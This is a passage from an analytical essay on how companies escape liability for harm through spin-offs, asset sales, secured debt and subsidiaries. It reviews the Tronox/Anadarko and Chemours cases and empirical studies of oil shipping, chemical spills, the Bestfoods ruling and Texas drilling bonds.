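Tronox raised about $537 million by borrowing and $225 million by selling shares to the public in November 2005, but Kerr-McGee left it only $40 million in cash. Tronox also took on $186 million of unfunded retirement benefits. In return, Kerr-McGee promised to reimburse up to $100 million of clean-up costs, but it would pay only half the cost, and only after Tronox had spent $200,000 more than its existing reserve at a given site. Tronox had received less than $5 million in reimbursements by March 2009.

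The separation was complete in 2006, and Anadarko bought Kerr-McGee for $18 billion within months. Tronox filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. The federal government and a trust acting for Tronox's environmental and injury creditors then sued to recover the value of the oil and gas business.

Kerr-McGee argued that it had separated the businesses because investors undervalued the combination. Gropper accepted that the split had sound business reasons, but he found that escaping the old liabilities had been a central aim. The evidence showed that company lawyers had spent time over 96 days in 2005 researching lawsuits about other failed spin-offs. A draft presentation to the board described the separation from the liabilities as "complicated under bankruptcy scenario", and executives had Lehman delete those words. Gropper ruled for the creditors on two grounds, finding an intent to hinder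 and delay them and also that the transaction was not for reasonably equivalent value and left Tronox insolvent.

Kerr-McGee said the transfer closed at the end of 2002, six years before the bankruptcy. That date would have put it outside the usual four-year limit and could have defeated the claim. But the companies had signed the main agreements in 2005 and backdated them, and Gropper treated all the steps as parts of one plan.

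Gropper put the damages between $5.1 billion and $14.5 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Bankruptcy Court Rules that Spinoff Was a Fraudulent Transfer* (2013). The trust had sought $25 billion. Analysts had expected a settlement of around $2.5 billion, and Anadarko had set aside about $525 million, according to the Lincoln Daily News. The two sides settled in April 2014 for $5.15 billion, near the bottom of Gropper's range. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Historic $5.15 Billion Environmental and Tort Settlement with Anadarko Petroleum Corp* reports that Anadarko paid in January 2015. More than $4.4 billion went to clean-up and other environmental claims, and an estimated $600 million or more went to injured people.

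That is a very large recovery, but it came nine years after the share sale and required a 34-day trial, and few companies leave such damaging written evidence. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that companies often move assets in this way without a court interfering, especially if they proceed over several years and obtain analyses from independent professionals. The ruling also went against a trend of relying on market evidence to judge solvency, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *New York Bankruptcy Court Awards Billions in Damages Arising from Corporate Spin-Off* (2013). In 2007, for example, a federal appeals court relied on the stock market's valuation of the food company Vlasic to find that it was solvent when Campbell Soup spun it off in 1998.

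### DuPont and Chemours

DuPont's separation from Chemours in July 2015 looks similar in structure. Chemours received DuPont's titanium dioxide and Teflon businesses, along with responsibility for claims over PFOA, a long-lasting chemical that DuPont had used to make Teflon. Chemours also borrowed about $4 billion and paid DuPont a dividend of about $3.9 billion. About 3,550 people were suing because they had fallen ill after PFOA from a West Virginia plant entered their drinking water, so this case, too, is mostly about pollution.

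The two companies settled those claims in 2017 for $671 million and paid half each. Two years later Chemours sued DuPont, alleging that before the spin-off DuPont had put the maximum cost of that litigation at $128 million. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2020 because the separation agreement required arbitration. Chemours had argued that it never freely agreed to arbitrate, since DuPont controlled both sides when it drew up the terms.

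In 2021, Chemours, DuPont and Corteva, another company formed from the old DuPont, agreed to share up to $4 billion of such costs over as long as 20 years. Chemours would pay half. No court had yet decided whether the spin-off was a fraudulent transfer. Chemours could bargain because it was still solvent and because its failure would have exposed the other two to the kind of lawsuit that Anadarko lost.

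### Selling the business and closing the company

A company can also sell its factory, brand and designs for cash, distribute the cash to its owners and dissolve. When someone hurt by one of its old products seeks compensation, the company no longer exists and the buyer never made the product. The rules of successor liability determine whether the buyer has to pay.

The buyer of a company's shares gets a company that still owes its debts. The buyer of its assets generally owes nothing for the seller's products, but most American states recognize four exceptions:

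- The buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the liabilities.
- The deal was a merger in all but name, typically because the seller's owners received shares in the buyer.
- The buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, with the same owners and managers.
- The parties made the sale to defraud the seller's creditors.

None of these covers an honest sale for cash to a stranger. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder months after its maker had sold its plant, name and goodwill to a company that went on making the same ladders. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable, partly because the sale had destroyed the man's chance of recovering from the original maker. Most states have declined to follow this product-line rule. The rule lowers the price buyers will pay for a dangerous business, so the seller bears some of the cost of future injuries, which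 is an advantage if the aim is deterrence.

Bankruptcy offers buyers better protection, because a judge can approve a sale free and clear of claims against the seller. The rationale is that buyers will pay more for assets without those claims, which leaves more money for creditors. The protection is weaker against people injured after the sale by a product made before it. In 2012, a federal court in New York refused to let such an order block a lawsuit by a driver hurt in 2008, five years after the truck maker's bankruptcy sale, because she could not have taken part in the bankruptcy case.

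In 1994 a family friend was trying to unload a pistol from Bryco Arms, a California maker of cheap handguns, when it fired and paralyzed seven-year-old Brandon Maxfield. The pistol could be unloaded only with the safety off. In 2003 a jury put Maxfield's damages at about $51 million and held Bryco, its founder Bruce Jennings and related defendants responsible for about $24 million. Bryco and Jennings soon filed for bankruptcy.

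At an auction in 2004, Bryco's former plant manager, Paul Jimenez, bought its gun-making assets for $510,000. He narrowly outbid a group organized by Maxfield's lawyer, which wanted to destroy the guns. Jimenez then made very similar pistols under the name Jimenez Arms. The assets sold for only about 2% of what the jury had ordered the defendants to pay, so they could never have covered the verdict. But production could resume without the debt, so the verdict did little to make later owners pay for a safer design.

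### Borrowing ahead of the victims

A company that borrows against its assets can keep using them, but the lender then has first claim on them. New York's taxi owners used this technique along with small companies. Che and Spier report that the owners often borrowed so much against their medallions that victims who tried to seize one found little value left in it.

Che and Spier use a model to explain why owners prefer secured debt and why they take on too much of it. In their example, with every sum multiplied by 1,000, an owner borrows to buy a $300,000 medallion, which keeps its value, and earns $200,000 from fares. An accident would cause $1 million in harm. The owner can cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% with effort that costs the equivalent of $18,000.

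| Loan | Victims can collect | Owner loses in an accident | Owner's gain from care | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000, lender paid before victims | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| $300,000, lender paid after victims | $500,000 | $167,000 | $16,700 | No |
| $500,000, lender paid before victims | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The first two rows show that, surprisingly, the owner is more careful when the lender ranks ahead of the victims. A lender who ranks behind the victims would lose everything in an accident, so it charges about 11% interest even if it expects the owner to take care. That leaves the owner with less profit to protect, and so less reason to take care. However, the victims would collect $300,000 less from an owner with secured debt.

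The danger is in the third row, where the owner borrows another $200,000 against the future fares and takes the money out of the business. An accident would then cost the owner nothing, so the owner has no financial reason to be careful.

In the general model, a firm needs to borrow k but can choose to borrow a larger amount, K. Its business brings in v. It keeps borrowing until

φ′(K − k) = F(v − K)

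The left side is what the owners gain from the last dollar borrowed, after the cost of getting it out of the firm. The right side is the chance that the harm will be small enough for the firm to stay solvent. The owners effectively repay that dollar only if the firm stays solvent, because otherwise it comes out of what the victims would have collected. If the firm has a 90% chance of staying solvent, borrowing another dollar is worthwhile for the owners as long as they can extract more than 90 cents of value from it.

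Che and Spier assume that the first extra dollars a firm borrows cost almost nothing to extract, so in their model any firm that an accident might bankrupt borrows more than it needs. If extracting any amount is free, even a firm that could have paid its victims in full borrows until nothing is left for them, and then takes no care to prevent accidents.

Companies can also securitize future income, such as lease payments, by selling the right to it to a separate entity for cash. Che and Spier cite legal scholar Steven Schwarcz's objection that this merely exchanges one asset for another, since victims can collect the cash if the company keeps it. The same is true of a loan. Courts rarely undo a genuine loan, but if the company pays the proceeds to its shareholders and then fails, creditors can attack that payment as a fraudulent transfer. The model therefore depends heavily on how easily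 owners can get the cash out.

### How common is it?

In *The Death of Liability* (1996), LoPucki argued that techniques like these could defeat the whole system of paying for harm through lawsuits. He compared business to a poker game in which players can win without risking their own chips. Large companies had mostly left their assets within reach of claims because insurance was cheap, complicated structures were expensive to run, and reputable businesses did not use them. But computers were making the record-keeping cheap. LoPucki expected competition to push more companies into these structures, and the social norms against them to weaken as that happened.

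The legal scholar James White replied to LoPucki in 1998 in *Corporate judgment proofing*, using data from Compustat, a database of the accounts of almost all American public companies. He looked at secured debt, the ratio of assets to liabilities, and insurance, and called LoPucki's story fictional. In *The inherent irrationality of judgment proofing*, Schwarcz also disagreed with LoPucki and concluded that the existing constraints were adequate.

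White provides good evidence against the claim that big companies in general were shedding their assets, but the evidence is weaker for the companies that matter most, those facing mass tort claims. White himself wrote that LoPucki's real concern should be mass torts, and few public companies face those at any one time. Company accounts also usually combine a parent with its subsidiaries, so they may not show which company has the money. Gropper found that Kerr-McGee's accounts did not meaningfully disclose the 2002 transfer, because it took place inside the group. Anyone applying White's method to Kerr-McGee in 2003 would have seen a large oil company with plenty of assets.

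Listokin (2008) ran a sharper test in *Is Secured Debt Used to Redistribute Value from Tort Claimants in Bankruptcy?* by looking only at public companies with large injury liabilities. These companies had less secured debt than otherwise similar companies, but they should have had the most if companies used it to put lenders ahead of injury victims. For example, a year before filing, companies heading for asbestos bankruptcies had considerably less secured debt than the average company that close to bankruptcy.

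This is strong evidence that large companies don't commonly use secured debt in the way Che and Spier's model predicts. Listokin also suggests that companies that don't use secured debt are unlikely to attempt more radical restructuring, but that doesn't follow, because a spin-off can protect far more than a loan can. Kerr-McGee's shareholders kept an $18 billion business, and a loan of that size would have required a lender and a way to pay out the cash.

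### What holds companies back

A company whose insurer pays for ordinary accidents has little to gain from hiding its assets. Taxes also discourage some of the techniques for doing so. A company that liquidates usually owes tax on the gain in its assets, and its shareholders then owe tax on what they receive. A spin-off avoids both taxes only if it meets several conditions, including a real business purpose. Taxes don't discourage borrowing, because companies can generally deduct the interest.

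Restructuring also makes borrowing more expensive. Tronox had expected to pay 7% on its unsecured notes but paid 9.5%. Lenders often protect themselves by contract. Kerr-McGee had promised the holders of about $2 billion of bonds that it would transfer substantial assets only if it transferred substantially all of them and the recipient took over the debt. It therefore told the bondholders' trustees that the oil and gas business was substantially all of the old company, and the new company took over the bonds. In court, it argued that what remained in the old company was worth more than $1 billion. The people with creosote claims had no such contractual protection.

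Reputation is harder to measure, but probably matters most to companies that sell to the public under a well-known name, and less to a producer of oil or pigment. Managers also risk their own reputations and jobs if a judge later examines their emails.

Most of these costs don't grow in proportion to the liability, but the gain from escaping it does. Kerr-McGee spent about $22 million on lenders' fees and professional expenses to move a business worth billions away from its old claims. Such costs are a weak deterrent to a company that expects a mass tort. A company facing a few ordinary lawsuits would never find them worthwhile, which fits White's and Listokin's finding that most large companies don't take on heavy debt.

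## Have hazardous industries shifted toward small firms?

White and Listokin studied the accounts of large public companies, but a company's accounts can look ordinary even when it has handed its dangerous work to a small outside firm. The American company Allied Chemical did this in 1973, when it hired Life Sciences Products to make the pesticide Kepone. Two former Allied employees owned Life Sciences, which was to buy its raw materials from Allied and sell the Kepone back to it.

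*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes the result. Kepone dust covered the plant floor, fumes sometimes stopped neighborhood traffic, and both companies were illegally discharging Kepone into the James River. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth only $32, and it never paid.

If many companies respond to liability in this way, hazardous industries should have more small firms after liability rises. Researchers have looked for this shift in data on oil shipping, chemical pollution and workers' exposure to toxic substances.

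### Small-firm entry in the 1970s

The best-known evidence of such a shift comes from *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, in which Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They argued that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave companies a reason to hand tasks with latent hazards to small firms, which might no longer exist by the time workers fell ill.

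According to Alberini and Austin, the study measured a sector's hazard by its potential liability for the long-term effects of toxic substances, particularly carcinogens, on its workers. Small firms entered the high-liability sectors in especially large numbers. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, quotes the estimate that evasion of liability had caused "roughly a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations" in the United States.

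Taken literally, this means that one in six small American corporations existed because of liability avoidance. That is hard to believe, since most small corporations do work with no serious latent hazard. Ringleb and Wiggins also counted new firms without tracing where their work came from. Some of those firms may have been ordinary competitors that benefited from having fewer assets to lose, as van 't Veld and colleagues suggested.

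The number of small firms can grow even when every firm is able to pay for the harm it causes. Hamilton (1998) shows this in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, using a model in which companies choose both their output and their level of safety. Suppose that doubling a heater company's output more than doubles the harm from fires its heaters cause. Once companies have to pay for that harm, each has a reason to produce less. If each company halves its output, and higher prices reduce the industry's total sales by only a quarter, there is room for 50% more companies.

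This happens only in markets where the new liability raises the cost of a company's last units of output by much more than its average cost. In those markets, the heaters become safer and every victim is paid. A rise in the number of small firms is therefore weak evidence of evasion unless other evidence shows that large companies gave up the dangerous work.

In *Organizational Responses to Legal Liability*, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb (1992) examined how workers' exposure to hazardous materials affected the change in the number of small firms in an industry and vertical integration, the extent to which companies carry out successive stages of production themselves. According to Brooks, they found that firms facing more liability for such exposure were more likely to split production between separate companies.

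If companies were contracting out dangerous tasks, we would expect less integration, which Hamilton's model does not predict. But companies also use contractors for their specialist skills or lower wages, and industries that handle toxic materials may gain more or less from this than other industries do. Ringleb worked on both studies, and both concern workers' exposure, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

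Brooks also cites research by the economist James Rebitzer on American petrochemical plants. Rules on employer liability encouraged the major companies to have contractors train and supervise some of the workers, although the companies were often better able to train and supervise them.

### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the minimum federal liability limit for a tanker from $250,000 to $10 million and allowed states to impose stricter liability. All 23 coastal states had their own liability laws, and 20 set no limit on at least some spill costs.

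An association of independent tanker owners had warned Congress that unlimited liability would drive out responsible carriers and leave the trade to single-ship companies with few assets. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar concern when he signed the Act.

Brooks tested the prediction with U.S. Army Corps of Engineers records of crude oil shipped by water within the United States. The table shows how much of that oil, in millions of tons, roughly 20 major oil companies carried themselves.

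| Year | All crude shipped | Carried by the majors | Majors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 178.4 | 48.7 | 27.3% |
| 1989 | 181.8 | 52.4 | 28.8% |
| 1990 | 176.2 | 109.5 | 62.2% |
| 1992 | 162.8 | 109.1 | 67.0% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 85.5 | 66.7% |

The majors' share more than doubled in one year and stayed high. They also began carrying more of their own gasoline and other fuels. Brooks compared this with the United Kingdom, which did not change its liability rules at that time. Between 1989 and 1990, the majors' domestic tanker shipments of crude rose by 114% in the United States and by 12% in the United Kingdom, where the increase had disappeared by 1991.

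A shortage of independent carriers does not seem to explain the change. The majors could have hired more of them, since most stayed in the American market and their rates, which rose around the time of the Gulf War, were back at earlier levels by 1992.

### Why a company might avoid a contractor that cannot pay

Brooks's explanation is that a contractor with few assets is careless, and that the company that hired it may have to pay for an accident the contractor causes, under vicarious liability (liability for what someone else did).

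In his example, an oil company earns 100 from an activity unless there is an accident, in which case it earns nothing and causes 1,000 in harm. Careful work costs 10 and has a 1% chance of an accident. Careless work costs 2 and has a 2% chance. If the company does the work itself, it chooses to be careful and expects a profit of 79, which is expected revenue of 99 minus 10 for care and 10 for expected damages.

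A contractor with 500 in assets can pay only about half the damages, so it does better by being careless. The two firms together then expect a profit of 86, which is 98 in revenue minus 2 for care and 10 for the damages the contractor can pay. The company cannot see how careful the contractor is, and paying it enough extra for accident-free work to make it careful would cost more than the care is worth.

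Let q be the chance that the company must pay whatever the contractor cannot. In the second row of the table, the harm is twice as large.

| Harm from an accident | Profit if the company does the work | Joint profit with a contractor | Contracting out pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 86 − 10q | 70% |
| 2,000 | 69 | 86 − 30q | 57% |

If the chance of vicarious liability, q, is 60%, the company uses the contractor when an accident causes 1,000 in harm but does the work itself when the harm is 2,000. Brooks concludes that for any given q, greater harm leads to less contracting out.

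That is too general. If q is 30%, doubling the harm increases the gain from using the contractor from 4 to 8. A company with another reason to ship its own oil, worth 6, would then start contracting out. In this example, greater liability makes contractors less attractive only when q is above 50%.

Oil companies had reason to think there was a substantial chance they would be held liable for harm caused by other firms. Florida made the owners of spilled cargo liable for clean-up costs that the ship's owner or operator did not pay. A New York court held that an oil broker could be liable for a spill even though the broker said it neither owned nor delivered the oil. In another case, a court allowed a claim against Standard Oil of California over a contractor's negligence, largely because the company had given the contractor safety manuals.

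An oil company's reputation could also suffer when someone else spilled its oil. A senior representative of Chevron's shipping business told Brooks that the company thought managing its own transport was the best way to reduce the risk of liability.

### How much the oil figures prove

Brooks acknowledges that the size of the damages and the chance of vicarious liability rose at the same time, so his data cannot separate their effects. The timing is also odd, because the majors owned 31% of American tanker capacity in both 1989 and 1991, although the crude they carried had doubled. They may have started by operating ships that others owned, or some of the jump may reflect changes in how the records listed operators. Their share of the fleet reached 42% by 1996, mainly because the independents were cutting capacity faster than the majors were.

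Brooks also counts an oil major's subsidiaries as part of the major, which is a bigger limitation. After the Act, many oil companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver. Exxon cited the Act as one reason for the new name but denied trying to avoid liability. Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. An oil company could therefore carry more of its own crude while still trying to shield its other assets from claims after a spill.

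Other companies tried to avoid the new liability more openly. Van 't Veld and colleagues collected press reports from the time, including these:

- At least one international oil company left the title to some of its oil in transit with a company that the fugitive trader Marc Rich controlled.
- Some refiners stopped taking ownership of oil until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own it on the way for at least 10 cents a barrel.
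- Shell, Elf Aquitaine and the Danish shipping company A.P. Moeller said that they would curtail shipments to the United States.
- Large shippers moved oil onto small "ferry" ships rather than risk bringing a valuable tanker into American waters.

Announcements like these are poor evidence of what companies later did. Brooks notes that Shell and Elf continued to charter ships to American ports, and that 25 of the best-known independent tanker companies hardly changed their American trade between 1989 and 1991.

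In the most systematic figures that van 't Veld and colleagues cite, single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The increase is large, but only the last year or so of that period came after the Act. Without figures for the years in between, nobody can tell how much of the increase was a response to the Act.

The two sets of evidence also cover different trades. Brooks counted shipments within the United States, but the press reports mostly concern companies that brought oil in from abroad. The large oil companies may have taken over more of the domestic trade while international shipowners were dividing up their fleets.

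### Small plants and chemical spills

Liability could also change which firms do the riskiest work without changing how many small firms there are. Alberini and Austin looked for evidence of this by comparing American states. Many states had their own versions of Superfund, the federal program that makes polluters pay to clean up hazardous waste sites. Federal law imposed strict liability, but some states used negligence for the sites that the federal program did not cover. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995.

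Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, counted chemical spills at fixed sites in each state over those years. They had no data on companies' assets, so they compared plants with fewer than 20 employees to larger ones.

In states with strict liability, 1% more small plants was associated with about 1.1% more acid spills, while the number of large plants made no clear difference. In states with negligence rules, 1% more large plants was associated with about 1.1% more acid spills, while more small plants was associated with fewer. Chlorine spills also rose with the number of small plants under strict liability, but neither the number of small plants nor the number of large plants had a clear effect under negligence.

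The pattern does not hold for every chemical. For ammonia, the difference between the two groups of states is not statistically significant by the usual standard, although Alberini and Austin treat it as significant. For a group of industrial solvents, strict liability had no clear effect on the number of spills once they accounted for each state's mix of industries.

The acid and chlorine results are consistent with large companies moving risky work to small ones, or with small companies taking less care because they could not pay damages. But there is little evidence that strict liability increased the number of small firms. About two-thirds of plants were small in both groups of states, and the national proportion rose only from 67% to 70% between 1987 and 1995. Alberini and Austin suggest in the abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that small firms may have specialized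 in riskier processes, but that their number "has not necessarily grown" in response to the laws.

Plants are an imperfect stand-in for firms. A plant with 15 workers may belong to a very large company, and the spill records usually did not identify who was responsible.

### Why the choice of law changes the result

The 1998 study also found that states with strict liability had 30% to 70% more spills of most chemicals than their level of industry would predict. Strict liability may have led to more spills, but states may also have adopted it because they already had many spills.

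Alberini and Austin examined this possibility in 1999, this time using the number of people injured in chemical spills. They estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability, based on its past spills and injuries, its industries, its residents' education and several other characteristics. States with more spills and injuries in the previous year were indeed more likely to have it. When they then used this predicted probability, instead of the actual law, to explain the number of injuries, the result reversed.

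| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of similar states | More than twice as many |
| Allowing for lasting differences between states | About 40% more |
| Modeling the choice of law | About half as many |

The size of the reduction is uncertain. A state's injuries in one year probably help to predict its injuries in the next regardless of its law, so past injuries are not ideal for isolating the law's effect. Alberini and Austin also used a simpler version of the standard errors because they could not compute the ones their two-step method requires. Still, the reversal is a good reason to distrust any study that compares places with different liability rules without examining why the rules differ.

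The difference between small and large plants remained after this change of method. Under strict liability, 1% more small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, and the number of large plants made no difference. Under negligence, 1% more large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. Strict liability may therefore have reduced injuries overall, while small plants accounted for a greater share of them.

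### Polluting sites inside large chemical groups

A company can separate itself from dangerous work by using its own subsidiaries instead of an outside firm. Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, studied the 67 largest chemical manufacturing groups headquartered in the United States. They checked which of the groups' American sites on a 2013 list appeared in the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's register of sites that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals. They also counted the layers of subsidiaries between each site and the parent company.

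| Layers below the parent | Sites with 10 or more workers | Sites on the toxic register | Share on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the parent itself) | 3,425 | 434 | 12.7% |
| 1 | 3,061 | 527 | 17.2% |
| 2 | 791 | 141 | 17.8% |
| 3 | 181 | 23 | 12.7% |
| 4 or more | 64 | 15 | 23.4% |

Lee and Bansal estimated that the chance of a site being on the register rose from 14.4% at the parent to 20.8% four layers down, after adjusting for differences in size, age, industry and location. They also scored states on environmental spending and inspections. The chance rose from 14.3% to 33.6% for groups headquartered in high-scoring states but hardly changed for those headquartered in low-scoring ones.

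About 84% of the toxic sites in the study's table belonged either to the parent company or to a subsidiary directly below it, and the estimates for the fourth layer of the corporate structure rest on very few sites. The table does not support the Strategic Management Society's statement, in a summary of the study, that the most polluting sites were overwhelmingly distant from their parent companies.

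However, limited liability already protects a parent with only one layer of subsidiaries, so it is more useful to compare sites owned directly by the parent with those owned by any of its subsidiaries. Subsidiaries owned 62% of the toxic sites and 53% of the others, a real but modest difference.

Lee and Bansal accept that the pattern could have innocent explanations. Groups may keep management near the top and production lower down, and acquisitions could have the same effect. Union Carbide, with 23 American sites, was a direct subsidiary of Dow Chemical, but Dow had bought it as an existing company rather than creating it to hold dangerous plants.

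They argue that protecting the parent must be part of the explanation, because the pattern is stronger where regulation is stricter. This argument is more convincing for regulation in the state where a site operates than in the parent's home state, even though the effect they found for the site's state was similar but weaker. More than 80% of the sites were outside the home state, so its inspectors had no authority over them. The data also come from a single year, so they cannot show whether any company moved a polluting site further down in response to regulation.

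The Strategic Management Society also reports that each additional layer was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. Ivey Business School's *New study suggests chemical companies are hiding their pollution* (2024) gives the same figure, and both credit it to Lee and Bansal. It presumably comes from their separate analysis of emissions from 1,186 sites between 2010 and 2019. Prechel and Zheng (2012) had found that groups with more layers pollute more, but they compared whole groups rather than individual sites.

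The emissions analysis gives each site its own baseline, so the result depends on sites that changed position within a corporate group, for instance after a takeover or reorganization. Such events can also bring new managers, products and equipment, which makes it difficult to attribute a change in emissions to limited liability.

### Independent firms and subsidiaries

These studies give little reason to believe that liability has shifted dangerous industries toward small independent firms. Ringleb and Wiggins provide the main evidence for such a shift, but several other things could explain the new firms they counted. The oil companies shifted work away from such firms when a contractor's accident could cost them a great deal, and the proportion of small chemical plants barely changed as more states adopted strict liability.

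The evidence fits better with large companies keeping control of dangerous work but placing it in a separate legal entity. Exxon did this with its tankers, whatever its reasons, and chemical groups do it somewhat more often with toxic sites than with others. A subsidiary lets the parent supervise the work, which addresses Brooks's problem of the careless contractor, but close supervision makes it easier for courts to hold the parent liable. Counting only small independent firms would miss this kind of restructuring.

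None of these studies covers consumer products, where the incentives may be different. In most American states, someone hurt by a defective product can sue its sellers as well as its manufacturer. A well-known brand that hires a manufacturer with few assets to make its heaters would probably remain liable for any fires they cause, so it should have less to gain from contracting out than an oil company does. It could still gain from using a subsidiary, but only if the subsidiary both made and sold the heaters.

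## Do firms that can avoid paying cause more harm?

Counts of small firms and subsidiaries show where dangerous work happens, but not whether companies do it less carefully there. Comparing firms that cannot pay with firms that can is also inconclusive, because poor firms often have older equipment and weaker management. A better test is a change in the law that alters how much a company can lose while its plants and managers stay the same. The best studies of such changes come from American pollution law.

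### Parents with less to lose

The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* decision changed the law for only about half of the country's polluting plants. Superfund makes the owner or operator of a polluted site pay to clean it up, but Congress had not defined when a parent company counts as an operator. The federal appeals courts, which each cover a group of states, disagreed. Some held a parent liable if it had the power to control its subsidiary, others held it liable only if it used that power, and the rest required veil piercing. The Supreme Court rejected the two broader tests, so parents gained protection in the regions that had used them and saw little change elsewhere.

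In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference to test whether protected parents let their subsidiaries pollute more. Suppose a chemical group has one plant in California, where before 1998 the power to control a subsidiary was enough to make a parent liable, and another in Texas, where courts already required veil piercing. If the California plant's emissions rise relative to the Texas plant's after 1998, the parent's finances or management cannot explain it, because both plants have the same parent.

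The study covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. It focused on chemicals released into the ground, for example in landfills, because those are the main target of Superfund clean-ups. A clean-up on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, which can easily exceed a subsidiary's assets.

In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic ground emissions by 5–9% relative to the other plants. Emissions of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as emissions of other chemicals. The percentages are inexact and do not convert directly into tons of waste, because Akey and Appel used logarithms of emissions and nearly 85% of their records show no ground emissions.

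Several checks suggest that the ruling caused the rise. Plants without a parent company had nothing to gain from the ruling, and their emissions did not increase. Air and water pollution, which Superfund mostly does not cover, did not clearly change. Parent companies also do not seem to have just moved chemicals from one region to another, because the rise also appears in each parent's total releases of a chemical.

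The plants polluted more because they did less to prevent it. They made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. In a typical year, plants had made such changes for about 5% of the chemicals they handled, so the drop is a little under one percentage point. Cheaper measures such as better record-keeping did not decline.

Output and employment did not measurably change. Shavell's model predicts that a judgment-proof firm takes too little care and also does too much of the dangerous activity, and these results support only the first prediction. Akey and Appel suggest that the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution are mostly fixed, so a company that saves money by not installing a new filtration system has no reason to make more of its product.

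A parent gains nothing from limited liability if its subsidiary can pay its own bills. As this theory predicts, the whole increase in emissions came from subsidiaries with below-median credit scores. The increase was also larger among parents in financial trouble and those whose executives' pay rewarded risk, although these companies differed from the others in other ways too. After the ruling, the proportion of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, compared with an average of 4.3%. Parents may have been leaving their subsidiaries with less money, or the extra pollution may have led to fines and clean-up bills.

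Investors seem to have valued the protection. Over the week or two after the Supreme Court heard the case, shares in parent companies with many affected plants gained roughly 1% relative to those in other parent companies. This is weaker evidence than the emissions data, because the gain took several days to appear and nothing similar happened when the Court announced its decision.

Parent companies can still be liable if they run a subsidiary's plant themselves. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Verrill, describes a Michigan ruling that held three parents liable for $120 million over air pollution at a coke plant. According to Mondaq, the subsidiary that owned the plant had no employees, and its parents' staff ran everything.

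### Making Texas drillers show they can pay

A 2001 Texas law provides another test of the judgment-proof problem because it increased what companies could lose, whereas *Bestfoods* had reduced it. The law required oil and gas producers to hold a bond or similar cover for environmental costs that they might otherwise leave unpaid. If small producers had been careless because they could avoid these costs, the law should have led them to take more care or leave the industry.

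Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied how Texas oil and gas firms responded to a rule requiring them to hold a bond. Each firm came under the rule when it renewed its annual license between March 2002 and February 2003. The Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose a later date. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had to hold a bond with similar firms that did not yet have to.

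The smallest fifth of these firms each earned less than about $27,000 a year, and four-fifths earned less than about $1.05 million. The table uses Boomhower's estimates, from the study's online appendix, of the percentage of firms that left the industry each year, with each year running from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
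| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

In Boomhower's main estimates, the rule raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. With about 6,100 firms renewing each year, that means 320 to 400 extra departures, nearly all by small firms. The overall exit rate in 2003 was lower than in any of the previous five years, so some of these firms may have left only a little earlier than they would have anyway.

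The rule also reduced the number of orphan wells, which are wells whose owners have disappeared without plugging them. These wells can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Before the rule, departing firms left about 0.08 orphan wells per lease they had operated. Afterwards they left about 0.025, and the total number of new orphan wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. These figures come from a 2014 list that omits wells the state had already plugged. The state had had more time to plug wells orphaned before the rule, so the true fall may have been larger.

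Violations of water protection rules fell by about a third among the smallest 80% of firms, after adjusting for the number of leases each firm operated. Violations by the largest drillers hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig across the state, or by 51% relative to Louisiana. The blowout figures are weaker evidence about small firms because half of the records do not reliably identify the driller.

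Production moved mostly to larger firms with better environmental records. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6% of the leases held by the smallest 60% of firms changed hands, compared with 9% in the surrounding years. For the most productive leases, the figure rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The remaining small firms' output fell by about 5% when they came under the rule, a drop that includes both wells they closed and wells they gave up to others.

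Some high-cost production did disappear, but Boomhower argues that it may have cost society more than it was worth. A well that earns its owner $5,000 a year looks profitable only if somebody else will pay to plug it. Boomhower estimates that an average orphan well does about $120,000 of damage. Most of that comes from a roughly 3% chance of polluting a water source. A survey suggests that Texans would collectively pay $4.3 million to prevent one such case. The damage estimate could easily be far too high or too low, but plugging the well alone would cost more than several years of $5,000 profits.

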